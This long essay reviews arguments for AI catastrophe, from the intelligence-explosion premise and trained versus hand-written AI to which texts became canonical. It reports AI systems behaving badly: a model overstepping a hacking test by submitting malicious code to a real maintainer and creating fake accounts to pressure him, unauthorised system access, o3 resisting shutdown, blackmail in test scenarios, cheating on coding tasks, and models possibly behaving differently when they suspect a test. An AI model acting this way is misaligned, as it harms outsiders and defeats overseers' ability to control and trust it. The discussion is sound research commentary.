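Harms and Collier were partly addressing different questions, since Harms was counting attempts and Collier was asking how well people could prepare. Suppose an alignment method starts with twenty faults, any of which would be fatal in an AI able to take over the world. If work on weaker AIs finds and fixes each fault independently with probability $q$, the chance that none is left when the first dangerous AI arrives is $q^{20}$.

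| Chance of fixing each fault beforehand | Chance that the only try succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

People get one try in every row, as Harms said, and gradual progress doesn't change that. But the risk ranges from near certainty to 18%, so having one try doesn't prove that people will fail. The outcome depends on $q$, and Collier's argument is best read as a claim that gradual progress raises $q$.

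A jump would keep $q$ low, because nobody would have had similar systems to practise on. But $q$ could also stay low without a jump. Harms mentioned that AIs too weak to take over may not scheme, because scheming wouldn't get them what they want. If an AI behaves well while its chance of success rises from 1% to 20%, then turns on people at 60%, its behaviour has changed suddenly even though its abilities grew smoothly. The objection from Adamczewski's reader still has some force, because if many AIs are judging their own chances, some will probably judge badly, and people will catch them.

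The strongest conclusion needs a sharp difference between the AIs people can safely test and the first one they must get right. The difference could be in motives or oversight, and need not be a jump in capability. Harms called it a hard call whether the first dangerous AI would be very similar to current models. That uncertainty is a good reason to worry, but it is hard to conclude from it that extinction is nearly certain.

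### When the premise became optional

Christiano's version of the case never required a sudden jump in capability, but *Superintelligence* did, at least for its conclusion that catastrophe was likely, if Adamczewski read it correctly. Yudkowsky listed the intelligence explosion first among his theses in 2013, but by 2016 he had loosened it to rapid capability gain. So the premise became optional in the argument that most critics were answering, and this change happened publicly over several years.

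Harms's essay supports this reading. Harms wrote that one of the most useful things to come out of the book, personally, was seeing that the core arguments don't depend on an intelligence explosion. If someone at MIRI found that instructive in 2025, the earlier texts can't have made it obvious.

The charge of implicit rewriting is weaker here than it was for value specification. Carlsmith announced the change, and Harms began by conceding that MIRI had long talked about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's remark to Collier, as she reports it, is about what his arguments depend on now. Neither his remark nor Harms's shows that critics in 2014 had attacked a premise nobody held.

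### The pace of progress in late 2026

When Collier wrote, she could point to several years of fairly predictable improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how well they predict unseen text before later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so one year at the new rate equals about seven at the old one.

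This is strong evidence of fast progress, but it doesn't show a discontinuity. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines with a breakpoint in February 2026, which measures a change of speed, and OpenAI built several models along the steeper line. The loss also doesn't capture later training, which produced most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that these two models score about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

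The evidence on an intelligence explosion is more indirect. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%.

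All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. That forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion. One of their simpler methods assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation, and still predicts such AI by about the end of 2027.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

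Other explanations rely less on AI assistance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Both might come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. To explain OpenAI's loss data, gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that two years of ordinary human research had produced results all at once, after a long period in which the company failed to scale up pretraining.

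Others doubt that benchmarks accurately show how fast AI is improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than those Google found.

The new evidence does not clearly favour either side in the dispute between Collier and Harms. Progress has been faster and harder to forecast than Collier's appeal to predictable trends suggested, and faster progress leaves less time to find faults in each generation of models. But progress has still come through a series of models from competing companies, as she expected, and no single AI has taken control. None of these figures measures how much of what people learn from one generation remains true of the next.

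OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed making gradual progress a deliberate policy, in which companies would agree on limits based partly on loss and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AIs well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If that remains true, a company could move down a smooth loss curve in small steps and still reach a dangerous capability without warning.

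## If the technology changed, why did the conclusion stay the same?

Yudkowsky had little regard for neural networks when he first made the case for AI risk. In the 2000s he mostly pictured machines that people would design part by part. He and Soares now write about neural networks, which are shaped by training and which nobody fully understands, yet they still predict that AIs will have goals that take no account of people. A Slate Star Codex post, which its author labelled uninformed speculation, raised the question of whether advances in machine learning required any change to the usual picture of AIs as strategic agents that maximise programmed goals.

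### Written by hand or shaped by training

A chess program from the 1990s typically contained a line where the programmers had set a queen's value at about nine pawns. Anyone who disagreed could change the number. The older texts on AI risk mostly described advanced AI as a program of this kind, with a goal somewhere in its code, and warned that people might write the wrong goal.

A neural network has no such line. It starts as a long list of random numbers, $\theta$, which determine its output for each input. Developers choose a loss function $L$ that gives a high score to outputs they don't want, then run a program that shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

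$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ measures how the loss changes as each number changes, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After a huge number of steps, the network may play chess very well, but any value it assigns to a queen is spread across millions of numbers, and nobody chose it.

The loss depends only on outputs, so two models that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, and they get whatever internal mechanism scores well.

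Yudkowsky and Soares sum this up by saying that AIs are "grown, not crafted". In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they list three points at which the makers' intentions can get lost: what the AI is trained to do, which preferences it develops, and how it satisfies those preferences once it has more power. A company that wants an assistant to help people might reward answers that users rate highly, which is already slightly different from rewarding help. The assistant may come to value something that went along with high ratings, such as signs of approval. If it later becomes powerful, it may find ways to get those signs that no user had in mind.

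The second of these points needs the most support. Equal loss allows for strange preferences, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues reject it because natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. The genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and nothing an animal learns during its life. They think a person's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

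That difference makes the evolutionary comparison weaker than the book suggests. But the example about interest is less reassuring than it looks, because medieval merchants who accepted the ban also devised contracts that earned interest under another name.

### What Yudkowsky expected in the 2000s

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided a mind into specialised processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Someone building a mind deliberately, with a theory of what each part is for, would think about it this way.

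He discussed neural networks directly in "Logical or Connectionist AI?", an essay of 17 November 2008. According to the summary in MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he argued that people treat logic-based AI and neural networks as the two opposing approaches, when they are only two designs out of many. He also wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, by which he meant that they had not yet succeeded, and that people should at least stop calling them revolutionary. But he added that this fact alone didn't justify any particular conclusion.

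Readers still argue about what he expected. His defenders say he was mocking the bad argument that networks must work because brains have neurons, not predicting that networks would fail. His critics answer that he wouldn't have written about networks this way if he had thought they would probably work. The critics seem right about his expectations, though he avoided a flat prediction. Collier says he was highly sceptical for years and has since admitted that this was a mistake.

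Three weeks later, in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he criticised people who admired neural networks for solving problems without anybody knowing how. He thought real progress required understanding what you were trying to make. When LessWrong reran the essay, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produces methods that outperform the ones people understand, even though nobody understands the new ones. The reader's comment has proved a much better forecast of what would work than the essay.

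Yudkowsky's chapter of the same year matters more to the AI risk case because he connected opacity with danger. He wrote that the user of a neural network has no idea how it reaches its decisions, and that the people who developed the technique hadn't been thinking about long-term safety. His main examples of technical failure were also trained systems. One was Hibbard's smile detector, and another came from a possibly apocryphal story about army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network worked on all their pictures but failed elsewhere, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather.

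By 2008 Yudkowsky had described a network that learns the wrong thing and shows no sign of it in testing. He expected, or at least hoped, that advanced AI would come from a more transparent design.

### Collier's objection

In her review, Collier accepts that AIs are grown and that this might make their values hard to control. But she objects that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft them. As she describes it, he argued then that an AI improving itself into a superintelligence would undergo a sudden and extreme change of values. She says Soares still believed this in 2022. If this is true, the method used to build the earlier, weaker system hardly matters, so she asks why the book spends a chapter on it.

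Collier also thinks being grown may make AI less alien. The most capable models learn from text that people wrote, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When they do harm, the reasons are often easy to understand. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back, which makes money for the company. The book's example of strangeness is "Sydney", the Bing chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. Collier doesn't find jealousy very alien, and she points out that developers have largely fixed the problem. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was very rare.

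She agrees that a fix for a small model from 2023 might not work on a far more capable and autonomous one. But she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present the failure as evidence without mentioning the fix. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because they bring in facts about current AI where these help and otherwise retreat to pure reasoning. In the chapter on why an AI would kill people, every counterargument they answer, such as that it might want trading partners or pets, had already come up by 2008.

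Collier argues that the best reason to think extraordinarily advanced AI is possible is that fairly advanced AI exists and keeps improving. Collier sees a tension between Yudkowsky and Soares's need for this evidence and their view that studying today's models can't teach people how to make later ones safe.

This last point isn't quite a contradiction, because current models could reveal more about future abilities than about future motives, just as a child's growth is much better evidence of their adult height than of how they will vote. But if so, Sydney's outburst is also poor evidence about future motives.

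### Testing the reply

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the danger comes from superintelligence, whatever people build it from. They say on the book's website, on the page *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, that they didn't write the book to warn about large language models (LLMs) in particular and aren't sure that LLMs are the shortest route to superintelligence. They discuss LLMs because this approach currently works and because it shows how little anyone knows about the minds that companies are growing.

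Some premises still apply despite the change in technology. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, so it covers hand-written and trained minds equally. Instrumental convergence applies to anything that plans well enough towards a goal.

The explanation of why an AI's goals would be wrong doesn't carry over so easily. "Five theses" argued that the makers of a hand-written AI would leave something out when they described its goals. For a trained AI, the explanation is that training may produce a goal other than the one it rewards. If companies build only trained AIs, the argument about omissions doesn't support the case that AI is dangerous, however good it was. The argument that an AI's values could change during self-improvement would apply to both kinds, but it has almost disappeared from the later texts.

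Omohundro imagined a machine that could improve itself by inspecting its own code and removing the flaws. But a neural network's weights are about as obscure to the network as to its developers, and building a better network usually requires another expensive round of training. The change in technology therefore strengthened one part of the older case but weakened the argument about self-improvement, at least until AI gets good at AI research.

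Reaching one conclusion from two starting points can still be a sign that it is right. Suppose a reader gives the conclusion even odds, and then meets two independent arguments, each three times as likely to hold up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. Now suppose instead that the first argument stops applying, and that its author, who is committed to the conclusion, looks for another. Such a person might find a plausible one 90% of the time if the conclusion is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The new argument then multiplies the odds by only

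$$0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5,$$

which takes the reader from 50% to 60%. (This is how much weight the argument deserves from somebody who can't judge it directly. A reader who can check each step doesn't need to care how its author came to it.)

Yudkowsky's record lies between these cases. The evolutionary argument became central only after neural networks had taken over the field, which makes it look like a replacement. But the tank story and the smile detector show that he was worried about trained systems well before that, and MIRI's technical agenda included the contraception example by 2017, before language models became impressive. The premise about hand-written goals was dropped because people stopped planning to build AI that way, not because it was refuted.

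Collier also overstates how little the conclusion changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the leading techniques of the day were unsuitable for building a Friendly AI, though in 2013 he still thought people could build one. By his older standards, the success of neural networks was bad news and he should have become more pessimistic, which he did. This may explain some of the confidence he had gained by 2022, although he never set out the calculation.

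### Do language models fit the older picture?

Barnett has argued that language models don't fit Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn, in which a weak AI feigns good behaviour. Bostrom thought such an AI might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who investigate, so that they trust the next system too much. Barnett replied that language models are general AIs and are actually doing what people want, not pretending to until they are stronger, so their good behaviour is better evidence than Bostrom's account allows.

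This is persuasive against the idea of a hidden plan, at least for the models Barnett had in mind. But Bostrom explicitly allowed for a treacherous turn without a hidden plan. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for years it does so by being useful and charming. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI was never pretending, so watching it earlier would have revealed nothing.

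In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguish the modest version of orthogonality, that a capable AI isn't automatically good, from a strong version in which an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals. Language models learn by imitating people, so their goals tend to be roughly human. The models also don't behave like maximisers. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make exactly a million paperclips and turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to picture a chatbot doing this.

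Salib and Goldstein did not assume this would last. Newer reasoning models have a second stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself and found strategies that struck people as alien. Salib and Goldstein wrote that this second stage might reverse any shift towards human behaviour that came from imitation. They added that human-like AI could be dangerous anyway, because people fight over scarce resources. They proposed giving sufficiently capable AIs some basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property, so that cooperation would be worthwhile.

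Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendliness of current models as weak evidence of their motives, because companies trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anybody's friendliness could be doubted in this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without some specific sign of a plot. The comparison leaves out what people already know about coworkers, who share our biology and have mostly proved harmless. Still, it reasonably places the burden of proof on those who suspect hidden motives.

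The book's online supplement does offer six signs, including models that blackmailed or chose to let a person die in invented scenarios, a model that cheated on coding tasks, chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues find all six distinctly human. A commenter on their essay thought the dispute was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

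A LessWrong writer who defended the older arguments rejected the whole approach. The writer argued that calling language models "AI" is misleading, and that the only known example of a powerful general intelligence is humanity, which is quite capable of deception and of ignoring what it was taught. A critic answered that humans also tend to care about one another and haven't destroyed the world. With only one example, either side can easily generalise from whichever feature suits its argument.

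### How human do an AI's motives have to be?

Carlsmith took up this question in an essay on the book's central argument, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic. He thinks it quite plausible that current AIs have strange underlying motives. But he doubts that this dooms anyone, because he thinks people should try to build AIs that follow instructions safely, a goal that leaves more room for error than building an AI to run the world.

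He accepts that if an AI pursues a slightly wrong long-term goal with enormous power, the result could be worthless to people. He wants an AI that rejects any chance to go rogue, in the way that an honest person doesn't consider stealing even when it would lead to something good. Its reasons could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it rejects those chances in the situations it actually meets. He compares this to image recognition, where networks that identify cats make some mistakes no human would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes.

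Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect more human-like motives than the comparison with evolution would suggest. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them care about it directly. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to shape its conduct. This makes it easier to train the model to care about them, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

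Like Collier, he thinks that people who worry about alignment often try to "have the evidence both ways", by counting Sydney against AI companies and ignoring all the chatbots that behaved. Probability theory supports him. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is very hard and a 20% chance of a serious incident this year, and would move to 60% if one happened. The two possible outcomes have to average out to the 50% they started with, so a year without an incident should leave them at

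$$\frac{0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.6}{0.8} = 0.475.$$

Each year without an incident should lower the estimate of risk a little, and a rare incident should raise it by more. Someone who never lowers their estimate after years without incidents isn't learning from the incidents either.

Carlsmith still worries that an AI that refuses one forbidden plan may find another that its scruples don't quite rule out, and that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power, and thinks anyone who has to do so should move quickly to a safer arrangement.

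### How models behaved in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

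The model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it what it thought of the attack. With about four added statements, it usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise, but even with sixteen, it attacked in every simulated run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

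Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's bad reasons for classifying the maintainer all supported the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they had no details of the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

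Other models did similar things less often. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six models did so in more than 8%, and two never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also provides evidence, covering four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' conduct was more excusable here, because the testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access and had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests such incidents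 are rare, but presumably few of those transcripts gave a model the same opportunity, and Anthropic searched for signs of internet access rather than bad conduct in general.

There is also evidence of restraint. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. Two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to take part, though they did so openly.

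Another result changed a reviewer's mind. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. They gave the example of a robotaxi that can plan a route through any city. The reviewer replied that it might find its way around a closed road without wanting to, just as a chess program defends its queen. A later note describes an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. About 74% of the grades were good when a bad grade would supposedly get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% were good when a good grade would supposedly get the author punished. The reviewer concluded that the models were steering by expected consequences, which is "not yet a goal". The grading also looks like kindness to the author, which is not a very alien motive.

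| Text | What it would have led a reader to expect | Fit with these findings |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2007 essay and Soares's cauldron talk | An AI pursues its stated objective and ignores whatever the objective leaves out | good on conduct, poor on the cause, since nobody wrote Mythos 5 a formula to maximise |
| *Superintelligence* | A weak AI may behave well until it is strong | poor for Mythos 5, which people caught; unclear for later models |
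| Ngo's report | Training may teach an AI to complete tasks by any means possible | good |
| Carlsmith's report | Weaker systems misbehave and get caught, and later ones may get better at avoiding detection | good on the first half; the second is open |
| Yudkowsky's 2022 list | Ability carries over to new situations better than good conduct does | good |
| The 2025 book | Persistence at hard tasks, and strange preferences of the AI's own | good on persistence; no clear sign of strange preferences |

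The incident is evidence against the view that an AI with a good grasp of human values would act on them. Mythos 5 could say that the attack was wrong and carried it out anyway, which is close to what Bensinger meant by a genie that knows but doesn't care. The incident is also a problem for Carlsmith's proposal, because he hoped that AIs with imperfect motives would reliably refuse to do this sort of thing. If AISI's guess about the training is right, Salib and Goldstein seem to have foreseen the effects of rewarding correct answers.

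But the model was trying to finish the exercise people had given it, and its reasoning justified the attack much as a person's might. This fits the "human drives" of Barnett and colleagues at least as well as it fits "alien drives". Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that a passion for finishing tasks is one of the unintended preferences they predicted, but it is far more ordinary than the ones they use to explain why nobody would survive.

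Anthropic's later models did much better in the 100 scenarios, and Opus 5.5 never attempted an attack. They were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising a test. Bostrom warned of this ambiguity in 2014, when no AI could have noticed that it was being tested. The institute is working on more realistic simulations, which would help separate the two explanations as long as the models can't tell the simulations from real use.

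## Have these texts become a canon, and for whom?

Checking old texts against new models is worth the trouble only if people still rely on those texts. Four habits among readers would be good evidence that a text belongs to a canon:

- Teachers assign it to newcomers.
- Authors cite it where they would otherwise have to give the argument.
- Critics choose it as the version to refute.
- Later authors use it as the starting point for their own view.

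None of these is enough alone, since a teacher may pick a text because it is short and a critic may pick one because it is weak. The answer may also differ between groups of readers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those least familiar with the concepts are also the least worried. Presumably none of these texts is canonical for experts with so little exposure.

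### What newcomers read

AGI Safety Fundamentals is an eight-week online course that an effective altruism group in Cambridge started running in 2021. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the announcement for the early 2022 course, the latest cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The first three weeks covered the case for worrying about AI and included about five hours of core reading. Participants spent 20 minutes on Ngo's report, 25 on Carlsmith's and 45 on one chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They also read Christiano's "What failure looks like", MIRI's "Four background claims" and part of a 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion.

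So Ngo and Carlsmith were on the syllabus, but as two authors among many. Ngo's inclusion is also weak evidence that other people valued his work, because he chose the readings. The *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* names him as the person who compiled and maintained it. Other teachers then copied his choices. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, for example, was adapted from the Cambridge syllabus and kept part of Ngo's report as required reading in the first week, so the two lists may reflect one person's judgement.

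Ngo did not insist on his own report, though. A former participant commented on the announcement that they had started the course assuming any superintelligent AI must have goals, as popular introductions seemed to. Ngo's chapter on goals and agency had changed their mind, and they were sorry that the new required readings no longer covered the question. Ngo agreed and considered using his own report, but decided that Carlsmith "does it better" and assigned Carlsmith's section on incentives instead.

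Some later courses are organised by topic. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a curriculum from the student group MIT AI Alignment, has weeks on outer alignment, inner alignment and threat models. In BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, participants survey the threats and then choose one of four to study: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The options do not include a takeover by misaligned AI, the subject of all four texts by Ngo, Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares.

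Lens Academy built an introductory course around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a comment on *Reflections on Lens Academy AI risk fundamentals*, its founder called the course an experiment and said the academy's other courses use dozens of separate resources. The founder was happy with the course so far, called the book imperfect but "relatively compelling" for beginners, and expected to add other material.

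Carlsmith has done best with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) includes his argument and calls the report "one of the central papers". The list leaves out Ngo, Bostrom and everything by Yudkowsky. It first appeared four months before the 2025 book, but the book was still missing after one of the entries was updated in April 2026 or later.

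### Citing instead of arguing

Before joining Google DeepMind's interpretability work, the researcher Neel Nanda drafted *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a guide to what alignment researchers do and why. He told readers he assumed they knew "a good introductory resource", rather than argue that AI is dangerous. His three examples were Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Ngo's report. This is the second habit, but Nanda treated the three texts as interchangeable, and they aren't. A reader who came from Bostrom would expect an AI to maximise something, and a reader who came from Ngo would doubt it.

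Bensinger used Yudkowsky's 2022 list in the same way, until he wrote his own introduction, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*.

Later authors have most visibly built on Carlsmith's framework. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes the case in five claims: people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals, such AI may seek power, it could succeed in disempowering humanity, people might build it without enough safeguards anyway, and work on the problem is tractable and neglected. It describes the dangerous systems as having long-term goals and plans, a good understanding of their own situation, and highly advanced abilities, which are very nearly the three properties of Carlsmith's APS systems. Only the fifth claim has no counterpart in his report, and 80,000 Hours has an obvious reason to add it, since it advises people on careers.

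The profile replaced a 2022 article, keeping much of Carlsmith's framework but changing the evidence. In the announcement, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Zershaaneh of 80,000 Hours described the old case as mostly theoretical and said the new one draws on recent experiments. For example, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

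People still write new introductions to AI risk from scratch. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, from about February 2026, starts with what the largest technology companies say they are trying to build. New introductions don't prove that the older texts failed, since people also keep writing calculus textbooks. But the introductions to AI risk don't share a set of premises the way calculus textbooks share a set of theorems.

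### Grace builds her own target

By August 2022 a critic could have chosen Ngo's report, Carlsmith's or Yudkowsky's list. Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, chose none of them. Earlier that month she had been the main author of AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022), which has nineteen entries, including the reports by Ngo and Carlsmith, so she knew that both existed. But when Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, came to state the argument she was criticising, she based it on "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading". It has three steps:

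1. Any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. Its goals will probably lead to a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control from people.

The second step contains two explanations. The one from 2013 is that nobody can point an AI at human goals and a near miss is worthless. The later one is that nobody knows how to give an AI any particular goal. The third step covers both a rapid takeover and a slow accumulation of power. Defenders of any of the four texts could find most of their argument in Grace's version, mixed with parts they didn't need.

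Grace's first set of objections concerned the word "goal-directed". An agent that always maximises some quantity has a reason to control everything, but a system can push towards a result without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. She imagined an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by making strategic plans and forecasting the market. It doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it for that kind of behaviour. She thought employers might well prefer this sort of AI, just as they often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

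Grace also questioned the fragility of value. Yudkowsky had argued that a future designed without any regard for boredom would be worthless. Grace replied that a face without a nose is also badly flawed, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People may leave out a whole component when they write down human values from memory, and she suspected that Yudkowsky's readers had kept his conclusion without updating it for machines that learn from examples.

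Grace's point about faces is a good objection to "Five theses". It is much weaker against the 2022 list, in which Yudkowsky worried about an AI that knows what people want and pursues something else. Grace saw this, and allowed that an AI's values could be arbitrarily far from human ones if training produced a system that only pretended to share them. The strength of her objection therefore depends on which text the reader has in mind, and she had not named one.

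Her choice is only modest evidence against a canon, because she said the post was not a literature review and that she hoped to read other people's arguments later. Still, nobody in 2022 seems to have thought it odd to criticise the case for AI risk on the basis of conversations, though it would be odd to criticise the theory of evolution on the basis of conversations with biologists.

### Eight researchers grade the list

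The same summer, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team tested Yudkowsky's list more directly by rating its 43 items. They published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, speaking for themselves and not for the company.

| How the team rated the items | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training doesn't instil the goal it rewards |
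| Most disagreement | 4 | a pivotal act is necessary; there is no plan |
| Most controversial | 16 | the world can't decide not to build AGI; abilities generalise further than alignment |
| In none of these groups | 14 | people get one critical try |

The team largely accepted Yudkowsky's description of the problem but split over the claims that make it look hopeless. For example, they mostly agreed that an AI may learn a goal other than the one its makers reward, but were divided over whether its abilities will carry over to new situations when its good behaviour doesn't. They also disliked the notion of a pivotal act because it assumes that a few people must end the danger with one drastic step.

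Even the agreement is hard to interpret. The team wished it had asked for two separate ratings, because people often agreed with an item as Yudkowsky had stated it but not with what it implied about the risk. "Mostly agree (misleading)" is a common comment. One person agreed that people could not yet look inside AI systems but added that they might do better later. Another wrote that they themselves could have produced the arguments they agreed with, and that the list wasn't particularly useful compared with what already existed, "except inasmuch as it shocks people into action".

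A text can be canonical without everyone agreeing with it. Eight busy researchers went through 43 items one at a time, which they wouldn't have done unless the author mattered to them. But one of the people who worked on the survey hoped other groups would repeat it, and later reported that none had.

Some LessWrong readers treat the list as especially authoritative. In April 2026, *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reviewed it again point by point and called it Yudkowsky's "most authoritative explanation of his views". The author wrote that young people outside the San Francisco Bay Area had not seen all the arguments for doom in one place until 2022. On this account, older members of the community would underestimate the list's importance because they had already heard most of its arguments. The author also believed that nobody had published a direct response or reappraisal since 2022, which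 is surprising if the list is the standard version of the case.

The author still agreed with most of the items, but concluded that four years of progress had supported Christiano's predictions more than Yudkowsky's. In particular, Christiano had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks and people to use it as a collaborator in research. The author complained that Yudkowsky's claims often depend on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which leave it unclear when, if ever, a new model would count against them.

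Academic philosophers have also picked different targets. Goldstein, writing with Salib, criticised Bostrom's paperclip maximiser as late as 2025, and MacAskill criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett and colleagues, who found no standard argument to answer, also chose the book, although Carlsmith's numbered premises would seem the natural choice.

### Ten arguments and a song

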